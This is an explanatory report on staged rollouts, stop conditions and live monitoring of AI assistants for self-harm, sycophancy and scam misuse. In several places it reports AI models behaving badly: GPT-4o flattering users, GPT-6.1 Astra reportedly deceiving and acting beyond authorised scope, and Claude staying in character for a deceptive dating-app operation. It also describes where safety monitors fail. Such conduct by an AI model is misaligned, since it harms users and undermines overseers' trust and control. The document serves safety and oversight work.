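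A company that has no conversations to replay, because this is its first assistant or because it keeps no queries, could use a public collection. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic, and were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better. This is much better than no forecast for a company launching its first assistant, but WildChat's users had also sought out a chatbot.

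### What a small stage can show

Releasing a model to a few people first, such as employees, can reveal failures that a forecast missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks that the company first released to a limited group of its own staff. They saw failures that its evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole task histories, and then restored limited access. But employees don't represent the public, and they probably test things that ordinary users never try.

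In the running example, a public stage of 1% has a million users and produces 5 million replies a day. The table shows how often to expect two kinds of failure as the stage grows.

| Share of users | Replies a day | One-in-a-million failure | One-in-100-million failure | Time for a 95% chance of at least one one-in-100-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | One every 2 days | One every 200 days | 600 days |
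| 1% | 5 million | 5 a day | One every 20 days | 60 days |
| 10% | 50 million | 50 a day | One every 2 days | 6 days |
| 100% | 500 million | 500 a day | 5 a day | 14 hours |

A failure that occurs once in a million replies will almost certainly happen on the first day of the 1% stage. One that occurs once in 100 million replies may not happen in the first two weeks, but after the full launch it will happen about five times a day. Few companies would stay at 1% for the 60 days needed to be fairly sure of seeing it. Some failures will therefore first appear in wide release, and the company needs to have a way to stop them in place before it expands the rollout. By the rule of three, even a week at 1% with no failures in 35 million replies is compatible with up to 43 failures a day at full scale.

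Staff may not notice a failure when it occurs. Suppose that five dangerous replies a day go out to the first million users and that reviewers grade 100,000 random replies daily. The reviewers will find a dangerous reply about every ten days. If one affected user in a hundred complains, a complaint will arrive about every 20 days, among thousands about slow answers. A classifier with 80% recall would flag four of the five, but only if someone had already built it for that kind of failure. A quiet week at the 1% stage may therefore mean only that staff weren't equipped to detect the problem.

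A small stage is enough to detect large rises in more common failures, such as emotional dependence, which deployment simulation got wrong for GPT-5.4. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a company would have to grade about 92,000 replies from people on the new version and as many from people on the old one. The 92,000 replies from the new version are less than 2% of one day's traffic at the 1% stage. Detecting a rise of only a tenth would take about 13 million replies in each group, more than the stage produces in two and a half days.

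Both groups have to come from the same week. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) may account for part of that. A team that compares this week's users with last month's could blame a new model for a change caused by the start of the school holidays.

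The choice of users for the first stage also matters. In the earlier example, all the dangerous replies occur in one language with 200,000 speakers. A random 1% of users would include about 2,000 of those speakers, who would receive five dangerous replies a day. If the company opens the assistant first to English speakers with new phones, it will see none during that stage, however long it waits. When a launch has to start in one language, each new language needs its own small stage.

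### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o more flattering, it already had most of these safeguards, including a trial with real users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which adds much about what happened inside the company.

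GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had already shipped five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The next one combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the new signal could reward sycophancy.

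The engineers produced many versions and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving some users a new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish in its praise, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in the hands-on testing, but some testers worried more about tone and style, and some felt the behaviour was slightly off. In both accounts,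 the offline evaluations and the A/B tests looked good, and OpenAI launched HH despite the testers' unease.

OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, even though sycophancy was against its published guidelines for the model. Its rival Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health.

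The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. One user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI, the worse cases included replies that fuelled anger or encouraged impulsive acts. Staff watched the signals for two days, then changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable while moving everyone over.

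OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check and thinks researchers naturally trust a number over a gut feeling. He rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flatter people on purpose. He also wonders whether the update was better for most conversations and bad only for personal ones. If so, its average scores could have been accurate and still hidden the harm. He adds that memory makes testing harder, since the same model behaves differently with each user's stored history, and no set of invented users can cover every history.

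The small trial failed because of what it measured. A longer A/B test with the same measurements would have given OpenAI more precise evidence that people liked being flattered. Staging the release over two weeks would have limited the number of people affected, and the first group might have complained in time. The actual rollout took about a day, and the team needed two more days to recognise the problem.

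Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI rolled back to, called GG and released in late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had been sycophantic. Going further back would have lost the gains in mathematics, science and coding that came with GG, so OpenAI made GG the default again. GG looked fine because everyone judged it against HH, the update it replaced. The first warnings had arrived in March, when Altman and other executives received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had.

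### Whether OpenAI's changes held

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates along with their known weaknesses.

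The next big release went in the promised direction. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back on delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Commercial pressure returned in October, when Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The memo attached to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

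The figures for GPT-5.4 show that testing for a problem doesn't guarantee a good forecast of it. By March 2026 OpenAI was tracking replies that encourage emotional dependence, a problem closely related to the one with GPT-4o. The simulation predicted that the rate of these replies would fall slightly, but the real rate rose two and a half times.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra ahead of its planned October release, the clearest evidence that behaviour can now block a launch. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported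 its own actions. Deception was on the list from 2025, so OpenAI did what it had promised. The decision was easier than the one in April 2025 because this time the evaluation results were bad. The cancellation did not test OpenAI's harder promise, which was to hold back a model that scores well and that users love if a few experienced testers dislike it.

### Writing the stop conditions beforehand

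Writing stop conditions before launch makes a team argue about them before anyone has a success to defend. In April 2025 OpenAI weighed testers' unease against favourable user data without a rule for what to do when the two conflicted. A simple rule might have been enough, such as this one: if two experienced testers independently object to the same behaviour, the launch waits until someone has built a quick test for it and run it on both the new and the old version. A rough test for flattery would have taken days, and it would probably have exposed the problem in GG as well.

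Numerical conditions should follow from the staging arithmetic. If one reply in a million is dangerous, the rule "stop after one dangerous reply" will be triggered on the first day of the 1% stage. A company that would carry on regardless should admit it and write down how many dangerous replies it will accept. Suppose it accepts five a day at this stage and wants to know if the rate doubles. A limit of 12 in one day would be reached by chance only about twice a year, but on any given day it would catch a doubling just 30% of the time. A weekly limit of 50 works better. The expected number is 35 a week, or 70 after a doubling, so this limit gives a false alarm in about 1% of weeks and catches about 99% of doublings. It can delay detection by up to a week, however, so the company may want both limits.

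These limits apply to failures that staff have confirmed. If monitoring finds only one failure in five, a weekly count of 35 becomes 7 and a doubling to 70 becomes 14, a difference that is much harder to detect. With 20 separate signals, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, there will be at least one false alarm in about 18% of weeks. A sensible first response to a modest alarm is therefore to stop widening the rollout and investigate, which does little harm if the alarm is false. The most serious events, such as a confirmed death connected with the assistant's advice, should halt the widening whatever the weekly count, until someone understands what happened.

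Usage figures should not count as evidence of safety. HH was favoured partly because users returned to it more often, but a flattering model would probably have that effect. Complaints should count as evidence of harm, even though the users who complain loudly are a biased sample. In April 2025 those users were right, and they noticed the problem before it showed on the dashboards.

A named person should have the authority to stop the rollout. That person should have a deputy, be reachable at night and at weekends (the GPT-4o patch went out late on a Sunday), and preferably not be responsible for meeting a daily-user target. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for holding back the model but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. An outside authority could plausibly approve a launch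 or require written stop conditions, but it would probably struggle to act within hours on a Sunday night, with less access to the data than the company has.

If one company distributes another's model, the contract has to specify which parts each company can switch off. A mobile operator that gives away someone else's assistant may only be able to stop handing out new subscriptions. A phone maker can immediately change what runs on its servers, but a model stored on the phone stays there until the phone downloads a new one.

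### What to switch off first

If staff know the source of the danger, the smallest change that removes it is usually best. If an assistant sends money to fraudsters, they can remove its access to payments and leave the rest running. If conversations go wrong only when the model draws on months of stored memories, they can turn memory off. Changing the system prompt can be even quicker, as it was for GPT-4o, but the model keeps the same underlying tendencies, and the new prompt needs testing like any other change.

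Switching off one language makes sense when the failures, or the gaps in monitoring, are confined to it. Its speakers may switch to a second language that they write less well, so staff should monitor how they fare. Restricting the assistant for children works only if the company knows which users are children. When nobody can tell which part is at fault, the company has to roll back the whole model. The April 2025 rollback took a day, which in the running example would mean another 500 million replies. A company can shorten a rollback by keeping the old version running for some users and rehearsing the switch before launch.

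The developer also has to check that the old version is better. It can test the current version, the previous one and older ones for the failure that triggered the rollback. A first launch has no previous version, so rolling back means withdrawing the assistant or returning people to a simpler voice assistant, such as one that sets timers. Conversations already under way are another difficulty because the restored model processes the earlier messages before it replies. If the withdrawn version repeatedly called a user a genius over a weekend, that praise will still be in the conversation.

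A rollback can hurt people too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was ready to accommodate them, and customers could soon choose a friendlier personality. In a later OpenAI measurement, 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In the running example, a rollback would change the assistant for 150,000 such users at once, including some it is supposed to protect.

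The company should prepare for this effect, but it is a weak reason to leave a harmful version running. The company can tell users what has changed and why, keep their saved conversations, and tell its support staff what to expect. For a slow-building harm such as flattery, making the change over several days may be safer, but when a model gives out suicide methods, every extra hour is hard to justify. In either case, the company should monitor distress more closely than usual in the days after a rollback, with a separate count for the people who had used the withdrawn version most.

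## Detecting self-harm and distress in live conversations

A company has to look for distressed users before it can count them. At the time of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published descriptions of how they detect such conversations and what happens next.

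### The path of a message

Detection starts with written definitions. OpenAI's, which it calls taxonomies, describe what a sensitive conversation looks like and which replies to it are good or bad. The classifier's training examples, the judge model's instructions and the human reviewers' labels should all follow the same definitions so that their results are comparable.

It is hard to decide whether to flag a novelist writing a suicidal character or a mother worried about her son. Anthropic's written protocol for its assistant, Claude, deliberately covers both fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm and people who want to help someone else. That makes sense if a flag only triggers a banner with a helpline number. If it might trigger a message to the user's family, flagging the novelist is a false alarm. A taxonomy therefore needs separate labels for whether the subject came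 up, whether the user seems to be at risk, and how urgent the risk is.

The later steps won't reliably find anything the taxonomy leaves out. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its first safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm. It gave the example of someone who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes they can drive around the clock, which ChatGPT might have treated as play and encouraged. Two months later, OpenAI added psychosis, mania and emotional reliance on the assistant to its standard tests. In 2026, researchers found that companies had still not extended their suicide protections to most other conditions, including eating disorders and substance use (Northeastern University, *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*).

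Next, a fast classifier checks every message. In the running example, 250,000 of the day's 500 million messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of only 4.3%. A judge model then reads each flagged message with the conversation around it. Suppose that it keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. (The earlier calculation used 1%, which is generous for a judge that sees only the harmless messages that most resemble distress.)

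| Stage | Real cases | False alarms | Precision | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 225,000 | 4,997,500 | 4.3% | 90% |
| Judge confirms | 202,500 | 99,950 | 67% | 81% |

After the judge has read about 1% of the traffic, about 302,000 flags remain, and two-thirds of them are real. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the judge keeps 2% of the false flags. If it kept 10%, about 702,000 flags would remain, and 29% of them would be real.

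The cascade misses 47,500 real cases a day. The classifier fails to flag 25,000 of them, which are very hard to find among nearly half a billion unflagged messages. The judge wrongly rejects the other 22,500, which are much easier to study because they make up about one in 219 of the flags it rejects. Reviewers who read 10,000 rejected flags would find about 46 real cases, enough to see what kinds of message the judge gets wrong.

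A confirmed flag can change what the user sees. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings and point them to help. Its classifiers block replies that break its rules, with stricter protection for minors and people who are not logged in. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would also route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On Claude's website, a classifier triggers a banner that offers a helpline or a chat with a trained person. Anthropic gets the contact details from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Users may also see a short safety plan to fill in, according to Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude*.

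A chatbot can recognise distress without referring the user to help. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes an October 2025 study in which general-purpose chatbots failed to point simulated teenagers to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations. A year later, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported the same pattern in new research. Chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to resources. This is a good reason to display the banner through separate software, so that it appears even when the model does not mention a helpline. A company should also measure referrals separately from recall.

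The most serious flags go to people, who may decide to warn someone outside the company (a later section covers these decisions). OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a process in which trained staff review a case before the company notifies an adult the user has chosen. Notification can fail even if detection works, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that this happened.

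### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often distress appears in ChatGPT conversations and how much a new version of GPT-5 had improved the replies. The table gives the main figures. The clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, while the other improvements are relative to the 15 August version of GPT-5.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
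|---|---|---|---|
| Users in a given week | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Weekly users at these rates in the running example | 150,000 | 70,000 | 150,000 |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | 52% (630 replies) | 39% (677) | 42% (507) |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, old and new GPT-5 | 77% → 91% | 27% → 92% | 50% → 97% |

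The message figure for suicide covers a broader set of signs than the user figure. The other two categories count possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency and of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Some people show signs of more than one problem, so adding the three percentages would count them more than once. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Using that number, Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the rates into about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning, 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment.

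OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such low figures a lot. If the detector wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 over a week, false positives would account for a third of the 0.15%. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no precision or recall for the detector. It also said its estimates might change materially as methods improved and that later figures might not be comparable with these.

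The falls of 65% to 80% are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say how common undesired replies were before. In the running example of 250,000 daily messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, a 65% fall would leave 4,375 undesired replies a day if the old rate was 5%, and 17,500 if it was 20%. "Undesired" covers any reply that does not fully follow the taxonomy, so it includes minor lapses as well as dangerous advice. The automated test scores don't give the real rate either, because OpenAI chose test prompts that were likely to produce bad replies.

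Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. When two clinicians rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If each reply had a correct rating and the clinicians made errors independently, 74% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 15% of the time. A judge model that agrees with one clinician 90% of the time has probably learned that clinician's preferences. One reply that OpenAI presented as a good example encourages a user who prefers AI to people to seek human contact, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better. Platformer described this as an odd way to reduce someone's dependence.

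These figures don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is available at night and doesn't know their family. Platformer cites an estimate that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users. The figures also don't show what happened to anyone afterwards. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another app or died. To learn whether the assistant itself caused harm, a company would have to compare similar people who used different versions of it, and follow them beyond the chat.

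Newer figures are scarce. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. If the October rate still held, about 1.35 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. The closest figure to a later rate of bad replies is from the deployment simulation study, in which GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. If the October message rate applies, that is one unsafe reply for every 13 or 14 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. This ratio is only rough, because the two figures come from different models, samples and definitions.

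### Why long conversations defeat single-message checks

A classifier that sees only the latest message can't recognize warning signs that depend on earlier ones. Asking how to find a new home for a dog is usually just a practical question, but it is a warning sign if the same person wrote an hour earlier that they didn't want to live. Such a classifier is especially likely to miss distress in young people, who tend to reveal it "indirectly, gradually, and inconsistently", according to *Teens Are Turning to AI for Support*, which describes tests by Common Sense Media.

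Weak signs of distress can add up quickly. Suppose that 0.15% of users are in danger, and that they are three times as likely as other users to make a certain kind of gloomy remark. After one such remark, the probability that the user is in danger is only 0.45%, which is too low for a classifier to flag. After five, the odds have risen by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, and the probability is about 27%. This calculation assumes that each remark is separate evidence, whereas five gloomy lines from the same song should count for little more than one.

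The assistant's own behaviour can also deteriorate. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as they grow longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then much later give an answer that breaks its rules.

Anthropic's test results from December 2025 show a similar difference. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately to nearly 99% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% and 78% of longer conversations, respectively. Anthropic graded the longer conversations more strictly, for example marking Claude down for pushing resources too insistently, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. In another test, Anthropic had each model take over real conversations about mental health struggles that older models had sometimes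 handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 73% and the older Opus 4.1 in only 36%. A company needs to run this test before it rolls back to an older model in the middle of such conversations.

OpenAI has since added tests and a form of memory. By October 2025 it had a test set of difficult long conversations, and it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on them. In February 2026 it said that it was also simulating extended conversations about mental health. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, an independent research group, also uses simulated users, which it adjusted to resemble the way real people talk to AI models. It also reports that other research found chatbots improving at recognising open statements of suicidal intent but still struggling with subtle cues over longer periods.

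The memory consists of *safety summaries*, which OpenAI introduced in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes a short factual note when a conversation raises a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or violence. ChatGPT takes the note into account in later conversations where it is relevant. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation.

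In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Graders gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more here than in an ordinary summary because a mistake in a note could affect how the assistant treats someone in several later conversations. A company that promises to keep no queries would have trouble offering such notes, though it could perhaps store them on the user's phone.

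### Setting one alarm for a whole conversation

False alarms add up over the messages in a conversation and over a week of use. If errors are independent, the false-positive rate per message must be about 0.02% to keep the chance of flagging a harmless 50-message conversation near 1%.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper from July, tested a simple way to control the rate for the whole conversation. A separate model scores the conversation after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, staff collect n conversations that people have labelled as safe and try out different settings. They pick the most sensitive one that satisfies

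(false alarms among the n conversations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ tolerated false-alarm rate

If the tolerated false-alarm rate is 1%, a threshold set using 1,000 safe conversations may flag at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 conversations, no threshold can meet that limit. The rule keeps the average false-alarm rate within the limit over many possible sets of calibration conversations. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for nearly every set, but it usually needs more data and catches fewer real cases.

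Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitors on step-by-step maths solutions and on two collections of harmful exchanges. Both versions of the simple rule kept false alarms within the limit. They were competitive with a more complicated statistical method and raised alarms earlier. They caught nearly all harmful exchanges when the scoring model was trained for the task, but with the general-purpose Llama Guard they caught fewer than 80% in conversations where people had tried to make a model misbehave. A fixed threshold does not adjust if scores drift as a conversation gets longer.

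The tolerated false-alarm rate is a problem for a mass launch. In one of the experiments, the rates ranged from 5% to 50%. If each user in the running example has one conversation a day, a 5% rate means 5 million false alarms daily. Lowering the rate to one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 labelled safe conversations and a far better score. The calibration conversations must also resemble those the monitor will see, and they may stop doing so whenever a new group of users arrives. Nobody tested the method on people in distress, so the study supports the way of setting the threshold but provides no evidence about how many suicidal users such a monitor would find.

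### Monitoring the assistant's replies

The assistant's side of a conversation may be easier to monitor than the user's. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, looks for eight kinds of reply that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm. In four, the assistant claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. In the others, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as a replacement for people, promises unconditional agreement, or helps invade someone's privacy. None is proof of harm, and the study doesn't try to detect suicide risk.

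The team generated 47,062 replies from several models and had a judge model label them for each of the eight behaviours. One person labelled a selection of 644 replies and agreed with the judge on 92.4% of the labels. The team then built a cascade in which a simple classifier passes likely examples to the judge, which votes three times on each. The classifier was set to catch at least 90% of cases in the tuning data. The table compares the methods on human-labelled replies held back for testing.

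| Method | Precision | Recall | Judge calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Judge on everything | 0.80 | 0.78 | none |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

The test replies contained the eight behaviours unusually often, so the cascade sent many of them to the judge. In a sample of 10,066 replies from WildChat, where the behaviours are rare, the cascade avoided 97.1% of judge calls. Checking all 500 million daily replies for eight behaviours would still leave about 116 million checks for the judge, each with three votes. A company that only wants to know whether a behaviour is becoming more common can run the cascade on a sample of replies.

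On WildChat, the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%, which is puzzling because the cascade is supposed to flag a reply only if the judge also flags it. Random variation between votes seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Nobody had labelled WildChat for these behaviours, so there is no recall figure for it.

The strongest evidence for the approach comes from 705 conversations in DelusionEval, a collection of chats with people whose conversations showed signs of delusion. After the cascade detected a behaviour in one reply, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to detect the same behaviour in the next. Different behaviours also appeared together far more often than expected by chance. A company could therefore ignore an isolated "I missed you" and investigate conversations in which such replies accumulate. Akpinar and colleagues have not yet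 shown that these clusters predict harm, and they warn against using them to judge individual users. But the method needs only the assistant's words, so a company could more easily use it while keeping a promise not to read what users write.

### Where the model and its monitors fail together

The cascade's 81% recall is an average over all messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. If 5,000 of the 250,000 daily messages drew a harmful reply, the cascade could catch only 30% of those 5,000, leaving 3,500 harmful replies undetected every day, and still average 81%.

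*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found this kind of weakness in September. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and worded each in three ways with the same intent. Given eight attempts at each request, Gemma-4-31B, the main model in the study, answered 340 at least once in one wording but only 12 in another. Karne then ran seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. Four were classifiers that read the text, and three used signals from inside the model.

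When requests used the wording that the model answered most often, the text classifiers caught 4% to 55% of those it answered and 26% to 63% of those it refused. The internal monitors caught 21% to 24% of the answered requests and about two-thirds or more of the refused ones. Both the model and the monitors reacted to a request's wording as well as to what it asked for, so they tended to be wrong about the same requests. Combining monitors barely helped. With false alarms held at 1% overall, flagging a request when either of two monitors flagged it never worked better than using the best single monitor.

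Karne retrained one classifier on harmful requests in all three wordings, and its recall on answered requests it hadn't seen rose from 24% to 98%. But it also began flagging 16% of harmless requests in one of the wordings, up from 0.6%. After harmless requests in the same three wordings were added to the training, that rate fell to 1.1% and recall fell to 89%. The retrained classifier also flagged about 9% of a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, up from 0.4% before retraining, and further training only halved that figure. In a self-harm monitor, the same side effect would mean more false alarms about people who exaggerate, such as a teenager who says their homework is killing them.

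Karne's requests were single English messages about many kinds of harm, so the percentages may not carry over to conversations about suicide. Karne also reasons that flagging a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. That holds when the aim is to stop a harmful answer, but a suicidal person still needs help after a refusal. A company should therefore report two kinds of recall, one for people who show signs of danger and one for conversations in which the assistant replied badly. To measure the second, reviewers can look for bad replies in a sample without using the classifier's flags, then check how many of the conversations with bad replies it had flagged.

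### False alarms and people who wanted to talk

The cascade in the running example produces about 100,000 false alarms a day. Some will concern novelists, students, people who are grieving, or people who mention a crisis they survived years ago. Even a correct flag can lead to an unwelcome response, since someone with suicidal thoughts may be in no immediate danger and want to talk about those thoughts.

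A user in distress may feel dismissed if the assistant becomes formal and repeats a phone number. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a model that did something similar, and concludes that "withdrawal is also a failure". The study covers only one model, OLMo, and five of the 5,040 possible orders in which a user could reveal seven risk factors. It compares the model's behaviour with clinical guidelines and does not measure the effect on people in crisis.

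The companies' figures measure only part of the harm done by unnecessary caution. Anthropic found that its late-2025 models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests about self-harm, but this rate doesn't show whether the answers were cold. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without safety summaries, but it tested this in everyday chats, where an unnecessary warning is least likely to hurt. A better test would ask people whether they felt heard after conversations about bereavement, fiction or past illness.

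NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. An alert from the system might have allowed someone to help her. But people may confide in a chatbot because it won't tell anyone, and if they expect an alert, some may tell nobody at all. No study described here measures how many would.

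A company can reduce the conflict by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak flag could prompt the model to ask gently how the person is, without changing the subject. A flag confirmed by the judge could add a banner the user can close, while the conversation continues. The company should contact someone else only after a trained person has read the case, and even then the alert can be wrong. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk of self-harm* quotes OpenAI as saying that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". For each kind of response, staff should track what share of users stop writing immediately afterwards, and compare it with the share among similar users whose conversations scored just below the threshold. If many more of the flagged users leave, the response may be driving away people it was meant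 to help.

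## Detecting scams and other organised misuse

Evidence of a scam is spread over many accounts, unlike evidence of a user's distress, which is usually in that user's own conversations. Most of the pieces look harmless, such as a polite message about an overdue payment that could come from any landlord. The scam's target never interacts with the assistant, and the person typing may be one of fifty workers who share scripts and hold several accounts each.

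Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human, while Claude wrote the messages for about three in every four profiles. Reading single conversations was almost useless, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app and no single exchange showed the deception or how the apps made money. In a few sampled cases, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A cascade that judges one conversation at a time would probably pass nearly all of this traffic, so a company has to look for suspicious accounts and groups of accounts.

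### From one account to a network

Repeated templates are a good place to start, because software can group near-identical requests without deciding whether they are harmful. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a gift-card fraud run through more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages. The operators put coded strings in their posts, which Meta believes they used to track their campaigns. A separate network had about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts with names apparently generated by a script, including some unpronounceable strings of Hindi letters. Those accounts had posted almost nothing, so a content classifier had little to analyse.

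*Translation at volume* is suspicious when one account translates for dozens of correspondents and the subject is always fees and deposits, though an export firm may do much the same. *Shared payment or device details* are less likely to have an innocent explanation. In the gift-card network, a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate number of accounts. Operators try to hide these links with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes.

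*Links between accounts* let staff move from one confirmed case to the next by searching for the same card, device, network address or template. But two users who share an address may only have bought access from the same reseller. Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

The assistant's owner can learn from tips about the parts of a scam it cannot see, such as messages arriving on a messaging platform or money leaving a bank account. Meta found one network of over 2,000 accounts by investigating email addresses from the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center, a US body, even though most of the accounts' activity on its platforms was only preparation for fraud.

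No single signal is enough to identify scam accounts at the scale of the running example. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million accounts belong to scam networks, and each signal appears at the invented rates in the table.

| Accounts showing | Scam accounts | Ordinary accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated templates (50% of scam accounts, 1% of others) | 5,000 | 999,900 | 0.5% |
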